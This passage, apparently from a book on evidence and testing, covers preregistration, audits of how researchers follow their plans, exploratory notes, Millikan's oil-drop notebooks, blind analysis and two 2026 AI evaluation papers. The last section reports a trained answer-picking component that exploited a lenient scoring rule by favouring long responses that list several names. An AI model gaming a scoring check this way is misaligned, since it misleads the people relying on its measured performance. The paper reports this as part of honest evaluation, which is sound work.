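The hypothesis field records whether the evaluator knew in advance which check to look at. In the earlier example of twenty checks, a single failure was strong evidence of a fault if the evaluator had singled out that check beforehand, and no evidence otherwise. Once the tests have been run, only the record can show which was the case.

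The sample and exclusion fields determine which results enter the calculation. As an earlier example showed, a system can look much better if someone blames its only failure on a loose cable and excludes that result, but loose cables do sometimes cause failures. Writing the exclusion rule in advance makes the evaluator decide what counts as a loose cable before knowing which result the rule will remove.

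If NASA had fixed the outcome field for its turbine blades, officials could still have proposed counting only broken blades as failures, but everyone would have seen that they were changing the rule. The last field does a similar job for explanations. An engineer who finds a saving of 2 ml may reason that the old seals were in unusually good condition, so the new one is better than it looks. That might be true, but if the engineer would also have counted a saving of 20 ml in the new seal's favour, the test could not have gone against it.

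Preregistration doesn't make a weak test stronger. A preregistered pass on the weak test still has a ratio of 1.06, and a preregistered oil-drop experiment that used the wrong viscosity for air would still have given the wrong charge for the electron. The evaluator could add to the preregistration an estimate of how often a faulty system would pass, which would at least record how much evidence a pass provides before anyone feels reassured by one.

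Researchers also depart from their plans for innocent reasons, and they can disclose it when they do. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, quote two good examples. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake, and reported both numbers. Another team excluded four participants who clearly had not followed the instructions, although the plan had no rule for excluding them. The team disclosed this and said that including the four did not change any of the results.

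### Registered plans and Registered Reports

Researchers can usually register a plan without anyone's approval, so they can register a vague one. Registered Reports, a type of journal article, have stricter requirements. Researchers submit their introduction and methods before they collect data, so reviewers can criticise the design while there is still time to change it. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the researchers carry it out as agreed.

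A registered plan restricts only the researcher, who can follow it perfectly, find nothing, and never publish. Economists in the survey described earlier thought that a null result made publication 14 percentage points less likely, and a researcher who shares that belief has little reason to write one up. A Registered Report removes that discouragement by also committing the journal to publish the paper whatever the result.

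Parapsychologists, who study claims of psychic ability, used a prototype of Registered Reports long before mainstream psychologists did. Wiseman and Watt (2026) report in *Study preregistration* that those early papers contained fewer significant results than traditional articles. Most scientists doubt that psychic abilities exist. If they are right, nearly all the significant results were false positives, and fewer of them means fewer errors. In most other fields, a fall in positive results could also mean that researchers were missing real effects.

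The meaning of "registered" varies by field. Maziarz notes that clinical trial registries date from the 1960s, when they were meant to help doctors recruit patients, and that the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov at first required few details of a trial's design and did not require a main outcome to be stated. Psychologists generally take preregistration to include an analysis plan. In economics the plan is optional, and about half of the researchers who use the profession's main registry for randomised trials leave it out.

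### Does a plan show how severe a test was?

For error statisticians such as Deborah Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was, though it does not make the test severe. If a researcher plans three tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, and reports only the one that came out significant, readers who have the plan can work out that the chance of at least one false positive was 14%. Without the plan, they would see a single test and assume 5%.

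Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, accepts this argument when researchers treat the plan as fixed, but only for Mayo's kind of severity. Karl Popper instead defined severity as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given background knowledge alone. This formula does not include a researcher's private reasons for choosing the hypothesis. Other scientists can judge from the published argument whether the prediction was surprising and whether a serious rival theory predicted something else. So, on Popper's account, a hypothesis can pass a severe test even if a researcher invented it after seeing the data.

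Rubin's argument has merit in the example of the twenty checks. If engineers already know which check is sensitive to a fault, and an evaluator reports that this check failed, the failure favours a fault by 16 to 1 even if the evaluator ran all twenty checks hoping to find something. But the argument is much weaker when the hidden tests all address the same question. If an evaluator runs ten independent tests of a false hypothesis, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one favourable result is about 40%. Popper's formula gives the right answer here only if "the evidence" includes how the evaluator chose which test to report. A preregistered plan would provide that information, which is missing from the published test.

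Rubin's other objection is that nobody can calculate a study's error rate if the researchers may depart from their plan. Supporters of preregistration often call it "a plan, not a prison", meaning that researchers should change a plan that turns out to be unsuitable. For example, a researcher might plan a standard test that assumes the scores in two groups vary by similar amounts, find that they vary very differently, and switch to a version of the test without that assumption. The switch is good practice, but an error rate describes what would happen if the researcher repeated the whole study many times, and in other repetitions other surprises would have led to other switches. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many different tests the procedure would include, which nobody knows. Rubin applies this even to a study that followed its plan, if the researcher would have changed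 the plan had the data required it.

Lakens replies that readers can ask which other analyses would have been defensible and whether they lead to the same conclusion. Rubin correctly answers that this does not recover the true error rate, but readers seldom need the exact rate. If there was one alternative test, also at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is at most 10%, and if the two tests nearly always agree, it is close to 5%. When researchers disclose a change, readers know which alternative to check, whereas without a plan they would not know that anything had changed. Disclosed deviations therefore seem to reduce a plan's value without destroying it.

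Rubin accepts that preregistration can be useful in industrial quality control, where testers understand their procedure well enough to keep to a fixed plan. Many evaluators of established machines are in that position. Those testing something new will meet more surprises, and Rubin warns that a plan may then do harm by making them reluctant to adopt a better analysis. Rubin also thinks people can give a registered prediction too much credit, since a lucky guess looks the same as a success for the theory behind it.

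### Exploratory work

At a psychology conference in 2018, the psychologist Rich Shiffrin argued that most scientific progress comes from unexpected results, so preregistration should not be a general rule. Others at the meeting objected to preregistering computational modelling. Someone who builds a model of memory, for example, tries a version, sees where it fails and changes it, so they can't describe the final model in advance. Shiffrin added that preregistration takes a lot of work, including for the reviewers who must read the plans.

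In *Don't Interfere with my Art*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, EJ replies that the burden on reviewers comes from Registered Reports, since a plain registration needs no reviewer. Even Registered Reports may save work, because reviewers can point out a flaw before the study instead of rejecting the paper after it. Researchers can still explore after registering a plan, which only shows which results came from exploration.

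EJ mainly worries that modellers count the same data twice. Suppose a modeller would have given an unusual model a 10% chance of being right, but then thinks of it while looking at data that favour it with a likelihood ratio of 5. The modeller's confidence rises to 36%. If the modeller then tests the model formally on the same data and counts the ratio again, confidence rises to 74%, when it should have stayed at 36%. A computer could return to its state before it processed the data, but people can't reliably remember what they used to think. The remedy is to test the finished model on new data, and EJ thinks preregistration is most useful at that stage.

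EJ concedes that a plan for the early stage may be of little use and may take more time than it is worth. The psychologist Danielle Navarro suggested instead keeping a laboratory notebook that clearly records every step. EJ likes the idea but notes that the natural first entry would be the modeller's initial thoughts, which amounts to an informal preregistration. The two sides seem to have little left to disagree about once both accept a dated notebook and a later test on new data.

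In *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023) argue that preregistration benefits exploratory studies too. They define theoretical risk as the probability that the predicted evidence will fail to appear if the hypothesis is false. In a test with a 5% chance of a false positive, this risk is 95%. A risky prediction that comes true is persuasive, so researchers have an incentive to make their predictions look riskier than they were. Readers know this, so they are unsure how much risk a given study took. Peikert and colleagues think the purpose of preregistration is to reduce that uncertainty, whether the risk turns out to be high or low.

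Suppose a real effect gives a positive result 80% of the time, and a reader thinks the study's chance of a false positive is equally likely to be 5% or 60%.

| What the reader knows about the chance of a false positive | Likelihood ratio of a positive result |
|---|---|
| It could be 5% or 60% | about 2.5 |
| The plan shows that it is 5% | 16 |
| The plan allows some exploration and shows that it is 20% | 4 |
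| The plan allows almost anything and shows that it is 60% | about 1.3 |

The plan makes the partly exploratory study in the third row more persuasive. The study in the last row is less persuasive, but the reader is no longer tempted to overrate it. The argument depends on readers responding to what a plan contains. Peikert and colleagues assume that readers judge evidence rationally, but the experiments described earlier give reason to doubt this. A reader who is impressed by the word "preregistered" and never opens the plan would treat all three plans as equally good.

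### Choosing a promising design before registering

Maziarz accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder, but argues that researchers can still select for the result they want earlier, when they choose a design. Many results depend on small details of design. Suppose an effect appears in three of ten reasonable versions of an experiment. A team that can guess which three will work may register one of them, follow its plan exactly and report a significant result. Because journals favor surprising results, another team then has a reason to register one of the other seven and report that the effect does not exist. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking", and it could fill a field with careful, preregistered studies that contradict one another.

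Each of these studies would still be good evidence about its own version of the experiment, but not strong evidence about the effect in general. The same problem can arise when a single evaluator has used a system informally for weeks, knows what it does well, and registers a test of exactly that. The system would pass whether or not it was sound, so the pass has a likelihood ratio near 1. Readers can't detect this from the plan, because everything in it is true. They might detect it from a run log that starts before the registration, or by asking someone who has never used the system to choose the test.

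### How closely researchers follow their plans

Claesen and colleagues examined every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. These came with 38 plans. Eleven were unusable for the audit because the final version was hard to identify or the plan left out basic details, such as the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose. (Maziarz reports the first figure backwards, as the share of studies that deviated.)

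| Part of the plan | No deviation | All deviations disclosed | Some deviation undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 studies | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusions | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

These numbers may sound worse than they are. Most differences in sample size were small, and an unplanned extra analysis counted as a deviation if the article didn't label it as exploratory. The studies were also among the first preregistered in psychology, and later ones may be better. On the other hand, Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too vague to contradict. Rubin also collects similar audits from five fields, and on average about three quarters of the studies had at least one deviation.

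An undisclosed deviation is worse for a reader than having no plan, because the badge suggests that someone has ruled out such deviations. The journal did not review the plans, so readers who wanted that assurance had to compare the plan with the paper themselves.

### What happened to positive results

If preregistration stops researchers from selecting favourable results, registered studies should report fewer of them. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered before publication, and only two (8%) showed such a benefit.

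Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Without a declared main outcome, these trials might have been able to select that measure and report a success.

Ordinary care for heart patients also improved around 2000, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change, but they do make some other explanations less likely. For example, the share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo was almost the same in both periods. The early trials more often measured things like blood pressure or the state of an artery, which treatments may improve more easily than survival, but this doesn't account for the change either. Among the trials in their list that counted deaths or events such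 as strokes, about half of the early ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

The contrast is even larger for Registered Reports. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

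The 96% figure is hard to believe as a record of everything psychologists tested. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need a 96% chance of detecting each effect, and most psychology studies have too few participants for that. The 44% figure is more plausible, but it's unclear from these figures how much of the gap comes from honest analysis and how much from the journals' promise to publish. Psychologists may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

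One way to separate these causes is to study ordinary preregistration alone. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded Registered Reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered studies on similar topics from the same years. Positive results made up 69% of the total in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. (The paper's discussion section swaps the two figures, but a one-point difference is negligible either way.) Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, with an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36, but chance could explain the difference.

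Van den Akker and colleagues had to count results differently in the two groups, so their comparison doesn't establish that preregistration does nothing to stop selection. For a preregistered study, they took the first result for each hypothesis in the plan. The other studies had no plan, so the researchers took every result except checks and openly exploratory tests. Those results include many minor ones, which authors have less reason to push towards significance. Most earlier audits that looked only at a paper's main hypothesis found 79% to 96% positive results in ordinary studies. The difference in counting could therefore have hidden a real difference between the groups. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a well-tested method for counting positive results in studies without a plan.

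They found a clearer difference in sample size. The median preregistered study had 216 participants and the median ordinary one had 116, and 55% of the preregistered studies included a calculation of how many participants were needed, compared with 23% of the others. A larger study usually provides stronger evidence whatever the result, so preregistration may help by making researchers think about the design, even if it doesn't change how they analyse the data.

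### Registration with and without an analysis plan

Economists can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, so registered trials with and without an analysis plan can be compared. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 had registered in advance, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without.

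One method Brodeur and colleagues used compares the number of results that just reach the threshold for significance with the number that just miss it. Close to the threshold, chance should put similar numbers on each side. A surplus on the significant side suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses or that journals preferred significant results. The team found no sign that registration alone reduced this selection, but articles with an analysis plan did show less of it, at least around the 5% threshold.

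This fits the mechanics described above, since a registration without an analysis plan leaves the analysis field empty. But the evidence comes from only 44 articles whose authors chose to write a plan. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might disappear if journals required plans, because reluctant researchers could write plans that commit them to very little. They wrote a plan for their own study but call the study exploratory because they can't prove that they posted the plan before starting the analysis.

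### How few null results reach print

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, had an AI model read 101,475 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. About 40,000 of them used statistical tests. Of those, 1.7% had abstracts that reported only null results, while 94% reported at least one significant result.

To find out how many null results there should have been, Briggs and colleagues assumed that three quarters of political scientists' hypotheses are true and that a typical study has a 25% chance of detecting a true effect. The chance that a test gives a significant result is then

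0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.20

Four tests in five should therefore give null results. If a study runs five independent tests, all five should be null about a third of the time. Yet the researchers estimate that a study with five null results has less than a 4% chance of producing a published abstract that mentions any of them. This figure depends on the assumptions, but more generous ones still imply strong selection against null results.

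Among the 1,098 preregistered articles, 6.3% had abstracts with only null results, and 39% mentioned at least one null result, compared with 18% of all the statistical articles. This is a noticeable improvement, but 93% of the preregistered abstracts still reported a significant result. An evaluator who judges a method or a product from published studies is therefore reading something like a run log with most of the failures removed, although preregistration has restored some of them.

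### A retracted success story

In 2023, *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, seemed to supply the direct evidence that the audits lacked. Several laboratories had tested 16 new findings with preregistration, large samples and other careful methods. They reported that 86% of the effects replicated and wrote that this justified confidence in those methods. Other researchers soon relied on the paper. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, for example, cited it as showing that preregistration and similar practices can drastically raise the replication rate.

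*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Jessica's (2024) *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the authors had misstated what they originally set out to test, wrongly reported that they had preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, and chosen among outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, searched for the preregistrations of the paper's pilot studies and found only a handful.

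The retraction removes one piece of evidence that preregistration works, but it does not show that preregistration fails. That evidence was weaker than it looked, because every laboratory in the project used the careful methods, which left no comparison group, and because a high replication rate could also have come from the choice of findings. A later project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, replicated 55% of 274 published claims, but the two projects tested different kinds of findings, so comparing their rates can't show what preregistration contributes.

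In this case, the critics could compare the paper's claims with the project's own files because the authors had posted them online. Without those files, readers would have had only the authors' statement that they had preregistered everything. In a comment on Jessica's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that preregistration can improve good science but can't turn bad science into good. He expects it to help indirectly, by making it harder to get impressive results from a sloppy study and so giving people less reason to run one.

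### Who registers, and what the audits measure

In most of these audits, researchers chose whether to register. Suppose half of researchers are careful and get positive results 50% of the time, while the other half are careless and get them 90% of the time, whether or not they register. If 80% of the careful researchers register and only 20% of the careless ones do, positive results will make up 58% of registered studies and 82% of the rest. An auditor would find a 24-point gap even though registration had not changed any results.

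Self-selection can also hide a real benefit, for example when researchers mostly register studies they already expect to give a positive result. Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that more experienced or more prominent economists were likelier to register, but experience and prominence don't measure how careful a researcher is. Kaplan and Irvin largely avoid the problem because every later trial in their sample was registered, but they compare trials from different decades. Assigning registration at random would avoid both problems.

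The audits count published results, so they don't directly measure drift, which is a change in someone's confidence. A researcher may preregister a test, publish the null result, blame the equipment and remain as sure of the hypothesis as before. Another may register nothing but keep honest notes and end up with the confidence that the results justify. The auditors also don't know which hypotheses were true, so they can't say what share of positive results would have been correct.

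To measure how preregistration affects confidence, researchers could ask many evaluators to test systems whose true condition the researchers know. A random half would preregister each test, and all the evaluators would state their confidence after each result. With enough evaluators, the researchers could average the signed changes in confidence, as Augenblick and Rabin suggest, and see whether the average drifts less in the half that preregistered.

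## Keeping reported findings apart from exploratory notes

A preregistration covers only what an evaluator thought of before the test. During testing, they may also hear an odd noise or see a failure in a part that nobody meant to examine. Ignoring these observations loses information, but counting them as evidence straight away usually gives them too much weight. Evaluators can avoid both problems by keeping reported findings, which can support a conclusion, in a separate record from exploratory notes. The notes can only suggest what to test next, and a note becomes a finding only after a fresh test.

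### What goes into each record

In the earlier example, only one of twenty checks is sensitive to a certain fault. A faulty system fails that check 80% of the time, and all the other failure rates are 5%. The evaluator doesn't know which check is sensitive and is 10% confident that the system has the fault. They run all twenty, and only check 14 fails.

| Field | Exploratory note | Reported finding |
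|---|---|---|
| Raw result | Check 14 failed, the other nineteen passed | Check 14 failed |
| How the evaluator obtained it | Routine run of all twenty checks, with no prediction about check 14 | New, independent run of check 14, planned in writing because of the note |
| Evidential weight | 1 to 1, since a sound system also fails one check in twenty on average | 13 to 1 in favour of a fault |
| Confidence in a fault before | 10% | 10% |
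| Confidence in a fault after | 10% | 59% |
| Next step | Run check 14 again | Look for the cause |

If check 14 had passed the second time, confidence in a fault would have dropped to 4%, and that result would also have belonged in the findings. Leaving out such results would limit the findings to suspicions that were confirmed.

Without the two records, the evaluator might interpret both failures as if the evaluator had known all along that check 14 was the sensitive one. Each failure would then seem to favour a fault by 16 to 1, and the evaluator's confidence in a fault would rise from 10% to 64% and then to 97%.

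The fresh test has to provide new evidence, so if the system always responds to the same input in the same way, the evaluator needs a different input that tests the same thing.

The weight field is the hardest part of a note to fill in. Here the evaluator knows there were twenty checks, but nobody can count all the noises, smells and strange readings that might have caught their attention, so an honest entry is often "unknown". The raw result needs its own field because an evaluator who stores only an interpretation may later mistake it for data, as in Fryer and colleagues' model.

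### De Groot and Tukey

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot drew this distinction in 1956, in an article later translated into English as *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research* (de Groot, 2014). He accepted the use of statistical tests in exploratory work, provided researchers realised that such tests "do not have evidential impact". He was also one of the first psychologists to argue for registering hypotheses and analyses in advance. According to *Back to future* (Zwaan, 2014), the translators found that other authors had cited the original only twice.

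De Groot complained that people who set out to verify a theory, and did it badly, would present the result as "exploratory research" to save it (quoted in Busato, 2024). An evaluator could do the same by moving a failed test into the exploratory notes. Dating each entry and writing a plan before each confirmatory test would make the move visible.

The statistician John Tukey, who did much to make exploratory work respectable, argued in a 1980 article, *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory*, that a willingness to see the unanticipated is central to such work (quoted in *Tukey quote I half-remembered*). He trusted graphs because he thought people spot surprises best by eye. But *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science* (2018) reports that he also thought it was madness to replace exploratory work with confirmatory work, or the reverse.

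Whether a result belongs in the reported findings or the exploratory notes depends on whether the evaluator had the hypothesis before seeing the data. The method doesn't decide this, because an evaluator can discover something with a p-value and confirm it with a graph. Some statisticians reject the division. In *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), Andrew Gelman argues that drawing a graph and calculating a p-value are both ways of checking a model against data, which is true of the methods but doesn't address when the hypothesis was formed.

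Mark Rubin and Chris Donkin raise a more serious challenge in an article that Gelman discusses in *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022). They argue that an unplanned test can be more compelling than a planned one, partly because the researcher is free to choose a test that suits the data. De Groot's phrase about evidential impact is certainly too strong as a general rule. Suppose a sound system failed each of the twenty checks only once in a million runs. A single unplanned failure would then favour a fault by about 40,000 to 1, and an evaluator who kept it among the notes until a second test would be disregarding strong evidence to follow a rule. The rule makes most sense when, as is common, sound systems produce odd results fairly often and nobody knows how often.

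### Unfavourable facts and Millikan's drops

In his autobiography, Charles Darwin describes a "golden rule" he had followed for many years of immediately writing down any fact or thought that went against his general results. He had found that he forgot these more easily than favourable ones. He believed that because of this habit, critics of *On the Origin of Species* raised few objections he hadn't already considered.

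This is one man's account of his own memory, and the experiments described earlier suggest instead that people remember vivid stories longer than statistics, whichever conclusion the stories support. But the rule takes little effort to follow. It also corrects for selective recording, since an evaluator who must write down every unfavourable result can't decide case by case which ones are worth recording.

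Robert Millikan's notebooks let other people compare his published results with his working notes. His 1913 paper on the charge of the electron gave results for 58 oil drops and stated that they were "not a selected group of drops" but all those he had studied over sixty consecutive days. Caltech has published facsimiles of the two notebooks he kept from that work, which run from October 1911 to April 1912. They contain many more than 58 drops, and beside some of them Millikan wrote comments such as "Beauty" or "Error high will not use".

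The historian Gerald Holton revealed this in 1978. During the experiments, Millikan was in a dispute with the Viennese physicist Felix Ehrenhaft, who claimed to have found charges smaller than an electron's. Ehrenhaft used nearly all his readings, while Millikan, who was sure that charge came in equal units, used his judgement about which drops to trust. Holton thought this conviction had helped Millikan get the physics right. But if Millikan had dropped readings because they looked like fractions of a charge, he would have assumed what he was trying to prove.

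Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history of science, went through Millikan's notebooks in 1981 and counted 175 drops. Many came from a period when Millikan was still getting the apparatus to work, but he also left out 49 drops recorded from the date of the first published drop onwards. Franklin found that including them would hardly have changed the value of the charge. It would have increased the statistical error, though, so Millikan's selection made him look more certain than his data allowed.

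*In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (Goodstein, 2000) argues that critics have misread the sentence about the sixty days. Elsewhere in his paper, Millikan refers to the drops on which he had made a complete series of observations, and Goodstein thinks the claim covers only those. On this reading, Millikan left out drops whose measurements he hadn't finished. But several pages of tables separate the two passages, and few readers would have connected them. The Online Ethics Center's *The Millikan Case* concludes that Millikan sometimes told readers about his selection and sometimes did not.

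In his 1913 paper, Millikan also openly favoured drops that took between 10 and 40 seconds to fall a measured distance, as Wilcox (2016) points out in *Robert A. Millikan meets the credibility revolution*. Millikan explained that an observer with a stopwatch can't time a fast drop accurately, and that air currents and the random jostling of molecules disturb a slow one. Wilcox would like to know why he chose exactly 10 and 40, but otherwise finds the selection reasonable, and is amused that critics spent nearly forty years on Millikan's hidden choices and ignored this one.

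There is good reason to treat the rule about speed differently from the note "Error high will not use". A reader can apply the rule without knowing what charge a drop will give, and can work out what would happen if the limits were 8 and 50 seconds. Neither is possible with the note, which Millikan could write only after calculating the charge.

The controversy over Millikan's choice of drops is possible only because his notebooks survived. He logged the drops he didn't use along with the ones he did, so later readers could repeat his calculations with all of them. Many other scientists may have selected more freely and have better reputations because they threw their notebooks away. Even a perfect log would not have exposed Millikan's largest error, because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, which affected every drop.

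### Predictions written before the result

A run log records what the system did, but not what the evaluator expected. People are bad at remembering their expectations once they know what happened. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the visits, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

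Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found something similar with scientific results in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*. In one of their examples, researchers inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that has just given birth, to see whether the virgin rat starts to behave like a mother. Some participants read that the first rat had done so, and estimated how likely further rats were to do the same. Others only imagined that first result and made the same estimate. The two groups had the same information, but those who thought the result had happened were more confident that it would happen again. The difference shrank when participants had to consider how they would have explained the opposite result.

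This means a surprising failure may soon stop seeming surprising to an evaluator. Someone who gave a system a 10% chance of failing may remember having given it 30%, decide that they had more or less expected the failure, and change their confidence too little. A written prediction at least lets them see the mistake. It is even more useful if, like the preregistration described earlier, it includes an estimate of how often a faulty system would pass.

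Both experiments show that memory is a poor substitute for a record. But no participant kept a record of their predictions, so the experiments don't show whether keeping one makes confidence more accurate. It might not, because an evaluator can look at an old prediction and explain it away.

### Hiding the answer until the method is fixed

Physicists often go further and hide the result from themselves until they have decided how to calculate it. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) reviews the methods. In a search for a rare event, a team can hide the part of the data where the event would appear and develop its methods on the rest. In a precision measurement, a computer can add a secret number to the result. The team can still check whether two parts of the data agree, because the number shifts both equally, but it cannot tell whether the result is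 the one it hoped for.

The KTeV experiment at Fermilab used a secret number to disguise its measurement of a slight difference between matter and antimatter. The computer might also have reversed the sign, so the physicists couldn't tell whether a change in their analysis moved the answer up or down. When they removed the disguise in 1999, they found 28 ± 4 parts in 10,000. An earlier experiment at the same laboratory had found 7 ± 6. If the team had seen its answer sooner, it would have had good reason to keep looking for mistakes until the gap narrowed, as Lawrence thought people measuring the speed of light had done. The blinded result still wasn't exact, and with more data and a better analysis, KTeV's final figure in 2011 was 19 ± 2.

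*Blind analysis: Hide results to seek the truth* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) recommends similar methods for biologists, psychologists and social scientists. For example, a colleague might swap the labels on the treatment groups until the analysis is complete. *A Method for Automatic Trustworthiness in Study Pre-Registration*, a post on an online forum, proposes a version for anyone who analyses data with a computer. The researcher writes the program before seeing the data and tests it on invented data. If the program finds an effect in data built to contain none, it finds effects too readily, and if it misses an effect the researcher put there, the study is probably too small. A simpler variant is to have somebody shuffle the real outcomes at random first.

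The post also quotes a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, who says her team is not allowed to change its analysis after looking at the real data. A reply to the post suggests relaxing this rule to allow unplanned analyses too, as long as people mark them clearly. This is the two-record rule again, and it answers the main complaint against blinding, that it might stop people from noticing anything new.

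The best evidence for blinding comes from medicine. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) reviewed 21 trials that used two sets of assessors, only one of which knew which treatment each patient had received. On average, the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated the odds ratio in its favour by 36%. Because both sets worked on the same trials, the difference can't come from more careful researchers choosing to use blinding, a problem that affects most studies of preregistration. But the review covers people judging patients, and there is no comparable measurement for people choosing how to analyse data.

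Forensic examiners have a special difficulty because their job eventually requires them to see the suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile. In the letter *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror and colleagues (2015) recommend a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies only the mark from the crime scene, and records what they see and how sure they are. They then look at the suspect's sample. They may revise the first judgement within limits, but the original stays on record, so a court can see what changed and when.

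An experiment by Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) shows why this might be needed. Five fingerprint experts each received a pair of prints they had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague told them it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called it a match. The sample was very small, and the experiment tested the effect of misleading information, not sequential unmasking. Sequential unmasking should protect the first reading of the mark from the influence of the suspect's sample, but not from what the examiner heard before starting, such as that the suspect confessed.

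An evaluator checking an AI model's answer could do much the same by answering the question and writing down their confidence before reading what the model wrote. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment recorded their initial confidence in this way, but they still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. An early record therefore lets someone measure later drift but doesn't stop it.

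### Two AI papers from October 2026

Two recent AI papers, both on fairly small models that anyone can download, illustrate these practices. Both separate planned results from unplanned ones, one more successfully than the other.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied what happens when a user challenges a chatbot's answer. Before generating any data, Tran registered two predictions. The first was that a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, would be better than the model's stated confidence at predicting whether the next answer was right. The probe's advantage was small, and chance could have explained it. The second was that the model's stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, while the probe's reading would not. Stated confidence fell instead. Tran reports the first prediction as inconclusive and the second as failed, and labels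 the rest of the paper exploratory, except for two later studies that were registered separately.

While looking at why the predictions were wrong, Tran noticed that different measures of confidence responded to different parts of what the user wrote. In further exploration, models corrected themselves when a user supplied the right answer but hardly ever when a user just asked again. On 200 trivia questions, supplying the answer corrected 65 wrong responses, and asking again corrected none. Some errors seemed almost impossible to remove without giving the answer away. Starting a new chat corrected none of 81 errors that remained after the question was repeated once.

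This last observation was a note, and Tran tested it as the rule requires. Tran registered in advance that the claim would fail for a model if any message that didn't contain an answer corrected 15% or more of such errors. In two new rounds of tests on four models, every rate was below 15%. Under a different scoring method, however, one message corrected exactly 15% of the errors on one model (24 of 160), and the paper reports this as a failure to replicate under that method.

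Another of the paper's exploratory results held up less well. The probe's reading rose on persistent errors in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but Tran had measured this on the same questions used to build each probe. On new questions, the rise held for only two of six models, so the 24 successes were much weaker evidence than they had appeared.

A finding labeled "exploratory" can still be strong, and a reader who discounts it because of the label may underrate it. The contrast between 65 corrections and none was unplanned, but it is far too large to be due to luck, and a similar contrast appeared in other models and datasets.

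In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026; a different Tran) built a system that decides whether to trust an AI model's memory or a document it has retrieved. They tested it on outside data three times. Before each test, they recorded the system, the rival methods, the scoring and their predictions in a file and calculated its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed, but not when it was written. To prove that they wrote the file before the test, researchers have to give someone else the hash beforehand.

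The first test gave mixed results, and Pham and Tran later decided not to use them as evidence. Their scoring rule had accepted any response that contained the right name. They had also used this rule to train the part of the system that picks the final answer, which then tended to pick long responses that listed several names. On their own development questions, the system's score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) fell from 48.9 to 19.2 under a strict rule, while the scores of rival methods changed by only a few points.

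Setting aside a completed test after finding a fault in the scoring looks like making an excuse for a failure. It is easier to accept here because the paper still prints the discarded numbers, and because the stricter scoring rule hurt the researchers' own system more than it hurt any rival.

Pham and Tran report their second test as a failure. On a set of general questions, the system scored 21.8, while two existing methods scored about 45. They reviewed the saved outputs and found that the system often chose a name that had come up on the way to the answer instead of the answer itself. Without those choices, the same outputs would have scored 46.5. That figure was an exploratory note, since it came from the same data that had suggested the repair. They treated it as one by retraining the system and testing it on new data.

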